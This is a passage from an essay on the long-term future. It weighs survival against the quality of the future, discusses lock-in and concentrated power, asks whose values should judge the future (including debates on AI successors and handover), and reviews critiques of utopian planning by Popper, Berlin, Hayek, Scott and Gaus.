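If society can prevent such threats, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect trade to lead to a mostly-great future on every kind of view they consider except linear ones. If it can't, they think such a future is likely only if value is bounded, goods and bads count jointly, and bads don't weigh very heavily. Preventing threats may therefore be worth large sacrifices.

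### Competition, lock-in and concentrated power

So far we have assumed that people get to choose their future. Competition might prevent this if the groups that spread fastest end up with everything, regardless of what anyone wanted. A false idea might also prevent it, if the idea is so infectious that hardly anyone who encounters it can give it up.

Lock-in, a state in which nobody can change some feature of society any longer, could also remove the choice. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill prefers a broader definition from *AGI and lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under that definition, a feature becomes locked in when its long-run outcome goes from quite uncertain to a much smaller set of likely possibilities, though the feature itself may keep changing. For instance, whether the United States or China came to dominate the world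 might settle a lot about the distant future, even if the winner's government later changed completely.

MacAskill argues that lock-in is possible even though almost nothing in history has stayed fixed, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. In the past, rulers died, their heirs had other ideas, and unexpected events ruined their plans. With advanced AI, a world government that wanted to preserve a constitution could train an AI to understand and enforce it, and put that AI in control of the police and the army. The government could store copies of the AI in many places and occasionally reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such institutions could pursue almost any values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

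Rulers wouldn't need all of this at the start. Ten secure years might let them arrange another twenty, and those twenty another forty. Lock-in could also happen without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science progresses as old scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, it could stop once people can choose the values of the next generation.

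Concentrated power also leaves fewer people to trade with. Suppose 1% of people have the right values. If we picked one person at random to rule forever, there would be a 1% chance of a near-perfect future, so the expected value would be about 0.01. If everyone had equal power, the 1% would certainly have a share of power, and if trade let them achieve 30% of the value of the best future, the expected value would be 0.3. Without gains from trade, the expected value would be 0.01 in both cases.

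OscarD argued, and MacAskill agreed, that having fewer rulers increases the variance of outcomes, which is bad if the first few percent of power in good hands do the most good. This counts against the earlier argument for a single decision-maker, which relied on the benefits of all the moral successes occurring together. In the same Forethought essay, MacAskill also expects dictators to be more prone than most people to sadism, narcissism and psychopathy.

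### How much would survival be worth?

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be. He raised this to about 10% because of the arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it to 5–10% after closer study. The estimate is a judgment rather than a calculation, and it is an average, so 10% could mean a one-in-ten chance of a best feasible future and otherwise a future worth almost nothing. Christiano similarly guessed that a mixture of humanity's long-term interests would probably be worse than his own values by a factor of perhaps 10, though he was judging by those values.

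We saw earlier that if humanity has an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future is worth 10% of the best, the problem of quality is 36 times as large as the problem of survival. In general, if *S* is the chance of survival and *Q* is the average quality of the future given survival, the ratio is

*S*(1 − *Q*) / ((1 − *S*)*Q*).

| Chance of survival | Quality given survival | Gain from perfect quality | Gain from certain survival | Ratio |
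|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.72 | 0.02 | 36 |
| 80% | 5% | 0.76 | 0.01 | 76 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 9,801 |

Survival may be worth even less than the table suggests. A world that only just escapes extinction is probably badly coordinated, so its future is likely to be worse than average. Another civilization might also replace ours if we died out. Forethought's essay on path-dependence gives a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually build one if humans died out but most other mammals didn't. If no species did, MacAskill thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of space. If these civilizations would be about as good as ours, preventing human extinction might be worth only a quarter as much as it seems.

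These estimates don't measure how easily anyone could improve the future. If the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving civilization would achieve 10% of the best future's value, a project that removed 1% of the risk of catastrophe would add 0.0002 of that value. To do as much good, the same effort devoted to quality would have to close about 1/3,600 of the gap between a surviving civilization's future and the best one. Many people doubt that anyone knows how to do even that.

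From 17 to 23 March 2025, during the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, readers voted on a sliding scale on whether it is better on the margin to reduce the chance of "our extinction" than to increase the value of futures in which we survive. The vote is hard to interpret because "our" meant all intelligent life that originated on Earth. If an AI killed every human and built its own civilization, that wouldn't count as extinction, so someone who most wanted to prevent such a takeover should have voted for improving the future. MacAskill warned that this would confuse people, and one voter openly ignored the definition.

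Several people in the *Discussion Thread* prioritized preventing extinction because they thought improving the future was too hard. One asked for an example of a project from twenty years ago that had aimed specifically at the future and was still meaningful. Another said that visions of the future they would have accepted a century ago would probably seem bad to them today. Someone else worried that people would compete over shares of the universe, since 5% more for utilitarian aims means 5% less for others. Those who favored improving the future replied that most of the world already wants to avoid extinction, while few people think about how to reach a worthwhile future afterward.

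MacAskill's case for lock-in is partly a response to these doubts. He estimates that this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the value of the future, mostly through events other than extinction or AI takeover. Even if he is right, we might be unable to predict which of our actions would improve the outcome, and the critics' doubts were largely about that.

Other voters thought the future might be worse than nothing. One observed that battery hens would have been better off if their distant ancestors had lost their place in nature before humans could domesticate them. Another feared that people would treat digital minds like livestock. If the future is bad on average, preventing extinction does harm, but improving the future still helps. The average can be negative even if the future will probably be good. For example, a 10% chance of a future worth −1 and a 90%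 chance of one worth 0.1 give an average of −0.1 + 0.09 = −0.01.

MacAskill sets aside the risk of astronomical suffering in his 5–10% figure, an omission he and Moorhouse call "a big caveat". The ratio of 36 also depends on leaving out that risk. MacAskill tentatively gives priority to improving good futures because he expects people to miss chances to do good more often than they create something bad, and because researchers have struggled to find reliable ways to reduce the risk of vast suffering. But critics say much the same about efforts to improve good futures.

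A future that scores low on this measure could still be wonderful, as Moorhouse pointed out in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. A reader in the same thread accepted that the target is small but asked why anyone should aim for it, since MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect us to miss. The reader would rather improve institutions, which could keep making society better, and society might settle somewhere very good without ever reaching the best. MacAskill's own goal of "viatopia", a society that is on track for a near-best future without yet knowing what that is, is closer to this approach than the metaphor of searching for an island suggests.

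## Whose standards should judge the future?

A future's score on the scale from extinction to the best feasible future depends on which standards we use. Citizens of the year 3000 might sincerely rate their civilization at 0.9, while we might give it 0.05 after reading a full description. We could judge it by our present values, by theirs, by the values we would have if we knew more and thought better, or by an impartial standard that doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

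### Judging by present values

The best argument for using present values is that people now alive are taking the risks, and hardly anyone has asked for their consent. Teslo (2026) makes this complaint in *Handing over humanity* about plans to let a benevolent AI direct civilization, and finds it hard to see where most of humanity would get to agree. Present values also needn't be very demanding. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes someone who would call the future great if their own part of it suited them and the rest contained nothing they found repugnant. That person could be content with a universe full of other people's projects.

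A devout farmer from 1500 judging our world would be amazed that almost all children live to grow up. She would also find that heretics preach openly, banks charge interest, couples divorce and many of her descendants have no religion. If she believes that unbelievers suffer forever, she might judge our world worse than extinction, because no amount of food or medicine could make up for that suffering.

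Most of us think she is wrong about hell. But our approval of the changes she objects to proves little, because the same history shaped our values. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, the economist Robin Hanson says that a change in values typically ends a fight between factions, after which the winners tell stories about why everyone should be glad. He asks how far we can trust those stories.

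Hanson expects our descendants to put us in the farmer's position, perhaps within our lifetimes. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future* (2023), he argues that human cultures are very malleable and have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He thinks this pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times today's pace, ten years would bring as much cultural change as five centuries do now. Even without AI, our descendants could then hold values we find appalling. Hanson adds that most people would probably have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming, so progress may have depended partly on their ignorance.

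Readers told Hanson that human descendants would at least share far more with us than AIs would, and he answered that they couldn't really explain why. One explanation is that all humans so far have had bodies that need food and children who need years of care, which limits how far a culture can drift, but that limit may not last. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson predicts that after enough further evolution our descendants will know that they simply value having more descendants. Few people alive now would call a civilization devoted to that goal a success.

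The fiftyfold figure is speculative, but the problem doesn't depend on it. As *The future of values* points out, if things go on as they have for thousands of years, our distant descendants' values will be as strange to us as ours would be to our distant ancestors. Anyone who wants to judge everything by the values of 2026 has to explain why people in 1500 would have been wrong to do the same with theirs. They can answer that we know more and argue more freely than people did then, but people in 2500 may have the same advantages over us, which would give their values more authority than ours.

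### Judging by the values of those who live there

The inhabitants of a future know what it is like to live in it, and their lives are the ones that go well or badly. If they love their world and we find it distasteful, we may be making the farmer's mistake.

People's approval of their lives is weaker evidence that those lives are good if their circumstances produced the approval. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster uses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, because the fox's wants have shrunk to fit his options through a process he doesn't notice. This differs from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes meeting severely malnourished women in southern India whose village had no reliable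 clean water. Apparently they had felt no anger about these conditions until a government program encouraged them to see their situation differently. Nussbaum concludes that we should consider what people are able to do and be, as well as how satisfied they are.

We can test the fox and the villagers by giving the fox a ladder, or the villagers information and real alternatives, and seeing whether they change their minds. But suppose a company designs a digital mind that loves sorting records and wants nothing else. It never had other hopes to lower, so it would go back to its records even if we described every other kind of life to it and offered it freedom.

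The philosopher Steve Petersen has argued that making such a mind need not wrong it, since its desires are as much its own as ours are, and we didn't choose our genes or upbringing either. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza disagree. They think anyone who creates a being with the moral status of a person should give it a proper sense of its own worth and the freedom to explore other values. Petersen seems right that the origin of a desire doesn't change how good it feels to satisfy it. An identical mind that arose by accident would have the same life. The objection is stronger as a criticism of the makers, who arranged for someone never to object to being used.

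Knowing whether inhabitants would approve of their own civilization also gives little help in choosing between futures. If two possible civilizations would contain entirely different people, and everyone in each would approve of their own, the two tie by this standard. A government could raise approval simply by creating citizens who are easy to please, much as the rulers do in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

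### Judging by what we would want if we were wiser

Ideal-advisor theories hold that what is good for a person is what a better-informed version of that person would recommend. In a 1986 paper, the philosopher Peter Railton imagines a traveler called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. The informed Lonnie may not want any himself, because he is choosing for the actual Lonnie, who is dehydrated.

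In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied a similar idea to the whole species when proposing what a superintelligent AI should do. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is in box B, so giving him box A doesn't help him. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what we would wish for if we knew more, thought faster, were more like the people we wish we were and had matured further together. The AI would act only where these wishes largely agree. Agreement isn't a simple majority vote, since a firm, consistent preference held by 10% of humanity might offset a weak, confused one held by 60%.

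Yudkowsky's main reason for not giving an AI today's values is to allow for moral growth. He suspected, as Evan Williams does in his argument about moral catastrophes, that something we consider normal would horrify our wiser selves. His candidates include sending children to school and keeping chimpanzees in cages. But he didn't want people to use the method on one another. If a politician claims to be following Fred's true wishes while Fred protests, we shouldn't believe the politician.

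He also saw a danger in extrapolating too far. He called an extrapolated wish "distant" if it would be hard to explain to one's present self, and he wanted distant wishes to have more power to forbid than to command. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp. That is a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecake that exists. Later in the paper he questioned building this rule in from the start, because rules that require broad agreement are hard to replace with better ones.

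In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks which improved version of a person should have this authority. A version of him with full information might need a brain the size of a galaxy. Carlsmith imagines this "galaxy Joe" showing him an ideal world in which light bounces among tiny, flowing machines that compute something he has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says that what they compute is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. Perhaps galaxy Joe sees something precious that Carlsmith can't, or perhaps his values have become alien to Carlsmith's. If value depends only on what a person's ideal self wants, no further fact determines which of these is true.

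The problem also arises without giant brains. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but turns nearly all its readers into egoists. An altruist who read it would say afterward that it had opened their eyes. Should the altruist's ideal self have read it?

Carlsmith considers several ways to pick the right procedure. Requiring full information isn't enough, because the order in which someone learns things may affect where they end up, and facts alone can't settle a conflict between two ultimate desires. We could use the person's present views about how to reflect, but those may conflict too, and this approach would mean the person could never be wrong about how to reflect. Using the views they would have after reflecting is circular. It is also a very easy test to pass, since people brainwashed into loving paperclips would approve of the brainwashing.

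The previous section asked whether reflection would lead different people to agree, but Carlsmith's problem arises even for one person. He suggests treating our possible ideal selves as advisors whom we are free to ignore. A friend of his was distressed that his own ideal self might be like Voldemort, and Carlsmith points out that the friend could refuse to follow that self. Many judgments would still be secure. For example, hardly any of Carlsmith's plausible ideal selves would want to torture cats. Lukas Gloor added in a comment that people who are unsure of their values have the most to gain from deferring to this kind of reflection, while people with firm convictions might give up something worth fighting for.

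### Judging by an impartial standard

Carlsmith accepts that if value comes from idealized attitudes, a perfectly coherent being that wants as much suffering as possible may be making no mistake by its own standards. We need an impartial standard to say that it is simply wrong. Likewise, if everyone in a civilization, now and later, agreed even after reflection that the pain of machines doesn't matter, they could all be mistaken only if value doesn't depend on their attitudes.

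It is hard to say what would make an impartial standard true. Carlsmith's *The despair of normative realism bot* examines the view that it would take facts about value beyond everything in our best scientific picture of the world. Rawlette's account of pleasure avoids this by locating value in how experiences feel. Either way, we can't apply the standard until we choose a theory of value, and we choose theories by reflecting. So in practice, someone who believes in an impartial standard has to rely on much the same fallible process as someone who doesn't, though the believer can hope that the process tracks that standard.

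### Human values or worthy successors

Moorhouse calls the view that great futures carry on recognizably human values "humanity forever". He contrasts it with AI market researcher Dan Faggella's idea of a "worthy successor". Both sides want to avoid obvious catastrophes, and Moorhouse thinks they might be able to trade, but they may disagree profoundly about what should come next.

TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes Faggella's definition of a worthy successor as an entity with more capability, intelligence and ability to survive than all of humanity, and "(subsequently)" more moral value. It is doubtful that moral value follows from these abilities, because a machine could be smarter than us and survive longer without feeling anything. The cosmologist Martin Rees would have us step aside if the machines are conscious, according to the title of his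 interview on Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory's *Martin Rees*. In the same series, The Trajectory's *Joe Carlsmith* describes the successor as a wiser civilization that uses AI.

In September 2025, Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the idea in New York. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI could remain a tool for people. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson, according to Sigal Samuel's 2026 Vox article *The people who want AI to replace humanity*.

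*Alignment and succession: the ideology of successionism*, a 2026 essay from the blog No Set Gauge, distinguishes the claim that AI should steer the future in place of humans from the claim that a universe with no humans or other organic life, only AIs having experiences, could be better than a human one. It criticizes the reasoning behind both with the example of someone who offers to replace a forest with plastic plants that have more of whatever we say we like about real ones. A commenter replied that plastic plants would obviously be worse, and described a better forest, with climbable giant trees, peaches, glowing mushrooms and no ticks.

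That forest is appealing because it has more of what we already love about forests, which in Yudkowsky's terms makes it a short distance away. Galaxy Joe's mirrors are far away, and a worthy successor might be too. Another commenter felt no more attachment to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilization of AIs, expecting neither to be closer to the commenter's present values. If Hanson is right about cultural drift, pointing to shared ancestry is not enough to rebut this view.

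A future could preserve human values without preserving human bodies. Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that many people who reject AI heirs still want posthumans to replace our biological species, as long as they themselves become the posthumans.

The more immediate dispute is about "handover", in which humanity survives but lets AI decide its direction. Teslo quotes Scott Alexander as preferring to let a godlike AI choose for itself and for humanity once we are satisfied that it is fully aligned. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) doubts that the head of Anthropic meant it when he rejected handover, and says that the public strongly dislikes the idea. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) also dislikes handover, but the only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not building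 superintelligent AI. Present values therefore seem to count against handover. The case for it has to be that an aligned AI would know better than we do what we would want on reflection, or what is good.

### Three futures that divide the standards

In one imaginary future, a billion people own ten billion digital servants who enjoy their work and would turn down freedom. In a second, the last humans have died childless after long, happy lives and left everything to wise, kind minds that share few of our values. In a third, wealth and power are shared fairly, but most people dislike living there.

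| | Contented servants | Strange successors | Disliked just society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present values | Disputed | Bad, for most people | Good in principle |
| Inhabitants' values | Good | Good | Bad |
| Values after reflection | Unclear | Unclear | Depends on why they dislike it |
| Impartial standard | Good for hedonists, bad if equal status matters enough | Good if the successors' lives have value | Bad for hedonists if people are miserable, good if justice matters more |

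All eleven billion inhabitants of the first future approve of it. Anyone who thinks it is bad must say either that being owned harms people even if they don't mind, or that a world can be worse without being worse for anyone in it.

Our values after reflection are the hardest standard to apply to the successors, because the answer depends on how far the reflection goes. A slightly wiser version of us might mourn the loss of everything human, while a much wiser one might agree with the successors. Under Yudkowsky's original rule, approval from such a distant version of us wouldn't be enough reason to bring that future about.

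In the just society, it matters why people are unhappy. Some might miss having servants, and would change their minds after a year at the bottom of the old order. Others might be unhappy because fair procedures take up all their evenings. Reflection would probably remove the first complaint but not the second, which might show that the society had neglected something important.

The standards overlap most on what to avoid. A future full of beings who are in agony and want it to stop would be bad by present values, by its inhabitants' values and on almost any impartial theory, and hardly any of our plausible ideal selves would want it. The standards overlap much less on what to aim for, and each standard has a consequence that is hard to accept. If present values decide, the farmer of 1500 was entitled to veto our world. If the inhabitants' values decide, designing people to be satisfied is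 as good as giving them something worth being satisfied with. If idealized values decide, the ideal self whose values count may be a stranger to us, unless we choose which ideal self to trust, and then we are relying on our present values. If an impartial standard decides, the best future might be one that nobody would ever want.

The inhabitants' objections are probably better evidence than their approval, because a designer or ruler often has a reason to make people content but rarely has one to make them complain. A society could therefore investigate every widespread complaint without treating silence as proof that all is well. Some of the complaints, though, would come from people who had lost an unfair advantage.

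## Why have critics rejected the design of ideal societies?

The philosopher Karl Popper built a theory of politics on the idea that people who can't agree on what to aim for often agree on what to avoid. He left Vienna in 1937, a year before Nazi Germany annexed Austria, and wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) in New Zealand during the war. In it he attacked blueprint utopias, detailed plans of an ideal society that their supporters mean to build as specified. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he found an early example in Plato's *Republic*, whose ideal state drew partly on Sparta and would have ended political change. Two of his contemporaries, the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin and the economist Friedrich Hayek, attacked such plans on other grounds.

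### Popper on ideals and force

Popper (1948) argues in *Utopia and Violence* that a plausible view of rational politics leads to violence in four steps. On this view, an action is rational only if it serves some end, so rational politics must first settle what the ideal state is and then plan a route to it.

1. Science can't choose between ultimate ends, and argument can't always do so either.
2. People will therefore support rival ideals, and some of their disagreements will be like religious ones.
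3. A blueprint is useful only if society sticks to it, so its supporters must win over or crush everyone who supports a different one.
4. Construction takes a long time, and people's aims change along the way. A new aim could make the earlier sacrifices pointless, so the builders have a reason to suppress criticism too.

The third step in Popper's argument is the weakest, because people with a distant ideal can also accept losing a vote. Sweden's Social Democrats kept a socialist society as their long-term aim for decades, but left office when they lost the 1976 election. Popper could answer that they had an ideal but no blueprint, since they let voters change the plan. That seems right, but then his argument applies only to those who refuse to let people change the plan, not to everyone with a distant aim.

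Chapter 9 of *The Open Society* also argues that redesigning a whole society makes it hard to learn from mistakes. If a government changes a hundred institutions at once and life gets worse, nobody can tell which change was responsible. A government that rules by force also hears few honest complaints. Popper recommends "piecemeal social engineering" instead, which means reforming one institution at a time, such as unemployment insurance or the courts. Mistakes then do limited damage, and people can find and undo them.

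In the lecture, Popper tells reformers to fight concrete evils like poverty and disease, and to leave happiness to private effort. He argues that the victims of an evil can describe it, whereas we know ideal goods only from dreams. He supports ambitious reforms, including a minimum income and an international police force. But he thinks our immediate duties are to the present generation and the next, and that no amount of later happiness justifies making one generation miserable. Anyone who accepts this will reject many of the trades between present and future that a linear view of value would justify.

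Piecemeal reform works only where people can undo their mistakes. The first rules for owning star systems might be permanent, in which case nobody could try them for ten years and then start again. Popper's reasoning suggests postponing such decisions, but it is little help if people can't postpone them.

The American sociologist Erik Olin Wright thought that people could test radical ideals in Popper's careful way. In *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2010), he asks whether a proposed institution is desirable, whether it would work and last, and whether we could reach it from where we are now. One of his examples is Porto Alegre in Brazil, where from 1989 residents' assemblies helped decide how the city spent part of its budget. A city can try this without first agreeing on what a perfect society would be. But Porto Alegre's experience is weaker evidence about a whole society run on the same principle,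 because the experiment relied on the ordinary courts, markets and elections around it.

### Berlin on values that conflict

In an address that The New York Review of Books published in 1988, Berlin says that almost every great thinker he read as a student assumed that every real question has one true answer, that there is a reliable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together. If all three assumptions are true, we can at least conceive of a perfect society. His earlier lecture, *The Decline of Utopian Ideas in the West*, identifies much the same assumptions behind Western utopias.

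Reading Machiavelli made Berlin doubt the third assumption. Machiavelli wanted a republic like Rome's, with bold and proud citizens, and he saw that people who practiced Christian humility could never build one. He claimed only that nobody could live by both moralities, not that either was false. Berlin found the same conflict between justice and mercy, between spontaneity and careful planning, and between liberty and equality, since "total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs". He concluded that a society in which all good things coexist fully is incoherent as well as out of reach. Anyone who promises a world where liberty and equality never conflict must mean something else by those words.

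Suppose we score societies out of 10 for liberty and for equality, and the best possible combinations are 10 and 2, 7 and 7, and 2 and 10. Berlin is right that no society scores 10 on both. But 7 and 7 is better than 5 and 5, so a society at 5 and 5 can improve, and a near-best future doesn't require every value to be at its maximum. His argument is a more serious problem for the scale if there is no answer to whether 7 and 7 is better than 10 and 2. He doubted that any general rule could settle such choices, which conflicts with completeness, one of the conditions the scale relies on.

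Berlin also had a practical objection. Every solution creates new problems that nobody predicted, so children who inherit the freedom their grandparents longed for will want something else. And people who believe that a final solution would make humanity happy forever will accept any sacrifice to reach it, even though the deaths are certain and the promised society keeps receding. Berlin thought Lenin and Mao reasoned this way, and he quoted the Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who compared the living to galley slaves hauling a barge for the benefit of others.

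The British sociologist Ruth Levitas defends a kind of utopian thinking that does not promise final harmony. In *Utopia as Method* (2013), she treats a picture of a better society as a provisional proposal for others to criticize and revise. She also applies the method to existing politics, to identify the unstated idea of a good society that a party's policies rely on. This answers the charge of incoherence, because a detailed picture can reveal a conflict that is hard to see in a slogan about freedom and equality. Berlin might not have objected, since he valued utopias for expanding the imagination and feared them only as guides to action.

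### Hayek on knowledge and priorities

Hayek made two arguments against running an economy by a single plan. The first is that a planner can't gather all the relevant facts. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) points out that much useful knowledge is about particular times and places, such as which ship is sailing half empty or which machine is idle. This knowledge changes quickly, and statistics lose it by lumping unlike things together. A planner therefore has to leave many decisions to people on the spot, who need a way to learn what is happening elsewhere.

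Prices provide this. When a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, so manufacturers use less of it or switch to substitutes, which become more expensive in turn. Thousands of people economize on tin, though hardly any of them know why it is scarce.

The socialist economist Oskar Lange had already proposed keeping prices without private ownership. As *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) recounts, a planning board would raise a price when it saw a shortage and lower it when it saw a surplus. Hayek would have to reply that a board can adjust the price of tin more easily than it can discover that a particular ship is sailing half-empty. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) separates his diagnosis, that knowledge is scattered, from the conclusion he draws from it about institutions. Even if the diagnosis is correct, it could leave room for a good deal of government,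 since a state can pay for everyone's medical care without knowing who needs materials such as tin.

Hayek's second argument, in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), is that a single plan has to rank every need of every person, and no society has such a ranking. People may agree that there should be a plan without agreeing on its aims. Suppose three members of parliament each favor a different plan, and each would rather have no plan than either of the other plans. All three want planning, but every plan loses to no plan by two votes to one. Hayek expected frustrated voters first to hand the decision to experts, who would impose their own priorities, and then to call for a dictator.

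The voting problem is real, but Hayek's prediction was too strong. He thought that once a state controlled the use of more than half of national income, as in Germany in 1928, it indirectly controlled almost everything. French public spending has been above half of GDP for about three decades, and France is still a democracy. This shows that a large state can stop well short of a single plan, but it doesn't refute his argument about such a plan, because much of the money goes to pensions and benefits, which people spend as they like.

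Hayek did not object to distant ideals as such. In his 1949 essay *The Intellectuals and Socialism*, he said that his side lacked "a liberal Utopia". He admired the socialists' courage and wanted thinkers who would work for free trade and freedom of opportunity however remote success seemed. His utopia would set general rules and let people choose their own aims within them. Such rules favor some ways of life over others, but they don't require anyone to rank everybody's needs.

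### What happened to Tanzania's planned villages

The political scientist James C. Scott looked for the same loss of local knowledge in actual state projects. *Seeing Like a State* (1998) discusses Tanzania at length. President Julius Nyerere wanted the country's scattered farming families to live in villages with schools, clinics and clean water, and eventually to farm together. At first he insisted that nobody should be forced to move. Few people moved, and in late 1973 he ordered the whole rural population into villages by the end of 1976.

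Officials moved at least five million people, and sometimes burned their old houses so that they couldn't go back. The officials preferred straight rows of houses beside main roads, which made villages easy to reach and inspect. But by Scott's account, about 60% of the new villages were on land too dry for permanent cultivation. Many farmers now lived a long walk from their fields, and what they knew about their old soils was of little use in the new places. Harvests fell, and the government had to import huge amounts of food. Nyerere remarked that the money spent on these imports would have bought a cow for every family.

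A severe drought in those years was also partly to blame, and many villagers did gain schools and clinics. Scott thinks the worst disasters happen only when four things combine: a state that simplifies society in order to manage it, great confidence in scientific design, a government willing to use force, and a public too weak to resist. He thinks big companies simplify too, so unlike Hayek he doesn't see the market as the natural remedy.

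Scott chose examples of failure, so it is hard to tell from them how often large schemes fail. The campaign that eradicated smallpox in the 1970s was also ambitious and scientific. But its staff changed their methods as they went and relied on local people to find cases, which fits his view that expert plans need local knowledge.

### Does advanced AI weaken Hayek's argument?

Better maps and soil data might have kept Tanzania's officials from choosing such dry land. In a column reprinted by Khaleej Times, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) considered whether AI could improve planning in general. He notes that the kind of knowledge Hayek described can't enter statistics, so even a very powerful language model would seem unable to capture it. He also raises a different problem for Hayek, which is that markets may no longer keep information decentralized if a few large companies control AI.

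Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, think AI weakens the argument in two ways. It turns the know-how of people on the spot into data that a headquarters can own, and it lets the headquarters process far more data at once. In their model, a headquarters works with *N* similar local managers and can coordinate only *K* of their operations. Coordination multiplies the payoff from a manager's extra effort by λ, and a manager working alone would get a fraction α of the uncoordinated payoff. If the headquarters can acquire the managers' knowledge, central ownership is certain to be better when

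λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 managers and α = 0.2, a headquarters that can coordinate 10 of them needs λ above about 12. If AI lets it coordinate all 100, it needs λ above only about 1.2. But if the managers' knowledge can't be transferred at all, local ownership, which Hayek favored, does better in the model.

Their early evidence comes mostly from business. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples, and Walmart later centralized decisions about what its stores would stock. But these companies had two advantages that a planner for a whole society would lack. They bought supplies at market prices, and they lost customers if they guessed wrong.

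In a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb argues that AI could instead favor decentralization. For example, a restaurant chain's headquarters knows about marketing and supply, and AI could give that know-how to the owner of a single restaurant. He also doubts that a model of firms supports large conclusions about Hayek and socialism. A reader of the Cosmos Institute's blog points out that even if AI never leads to total central planning, society could become much more centralized than it is now.

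There is still little evidence on planning itself. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* simulated both kinds of system, but says its experiment doesn't yet include a common problem of discovering new knowledge, which was Hayek's main concern. Distance may also preserve local decision-making. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of Mars rovers, which have to act on their own because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. A signal to the nearest star and back would take over eight years. A civilization spread across a galaxy couldn't wait for instructions, although it could send the same AI planner everywhere.

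This has little effect on Hayek's second argument, because an AI that knew exactly how badly two families wanted the same house would still need a rule for choosing between them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect concentrated economic power to bring concentrated political power, so Hayek's political warning becomes more urgent if AI does make central control more efficient.

### When getting closer to the ideal makes things worse

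Even with plenty of knowledge and no coercion, a society can go wrong by copying an ideal one feature at a time. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published the general theory of the second best, which holds that if we can't meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting the others may do harm.

A hypothetical factory is the only seller of its product and pays nothing for its pollution. Buyers will take *Q* units at a price of 100 − *Q*. Each unit costs 20 to make and does 50 in damage to the neighbors. The net benefit to everyone is 30*Q* − *Q*²/2. An ideal economy would have competing sellers and a pollution charge of 50 per unit.

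| | Units made | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no charge | 40 | 400 |
| Competition, no charge | 80 | −800 |
| Monopoly with charge | 15 | 337.5 |
| Competition with charge | 30 | 450 |

Either reform alone makes things worse, because the monopolist was already holding production down, but both together make things better. This is a problem for someone who copies only the easiest part of the ideal. It is also a problem for Popper, because a government that tried one reform at a time would reverse each one and never reach the best result.

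The philosopher Gerald Gaus generalized the problem in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He pictures possible societies as a landscape in which similar societies are close together and more just ones are higher up. If the ground rises smoothly to one peak, we can reach it by walking uphill, without knowing where it is. If the ground is completely jagged, knowing where the highest peak is doesn't help, because a society very close to it might be terrible. An ideal is useful only between these extremes, where there are several peaks and we might climb a lower one.

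But we understand societies like our own much better than distant ones. Gaus thinks we will therefore often face "The Choice" between a nearby improvement that we understand and a distant ideal that we don't. Suppose a familiar reform would raise our society's score from 50 to 60. The ideal seems to be worth 90, but there is an even chance that we have misjudged it and its true score is 20. Its expected score is then 55, so the familiar reform is better, even before we count any losses on the way to the ideal. If we were 70% confident in the ideal, its expected score would be 69 and we should pursue it, unless those losses were too great. Gaus believes we are rarely entitled to that much confidence, and he would rather have a society where people with different ideals explore and learn from one another.

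David Estlund's *Utopophobia* (2020) defends ideals that may never come about. People too selfish to stop dumping rubbish by the roadside still ought to stop, and likewise a theory of justice isn't false just because people won't live up to it. Estlund accepts the lesson of the second best, and warns against the "fallacy of approximation", the assumption that being more like the ideal is always better. He also thinks that understanding justice might be worthwhile even if, like some mathematics, it had no practical use. His argument supports ideals as standards of judgment, but Gaus was asking whether they can guide us.

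### Which arguments apply to every ideal?

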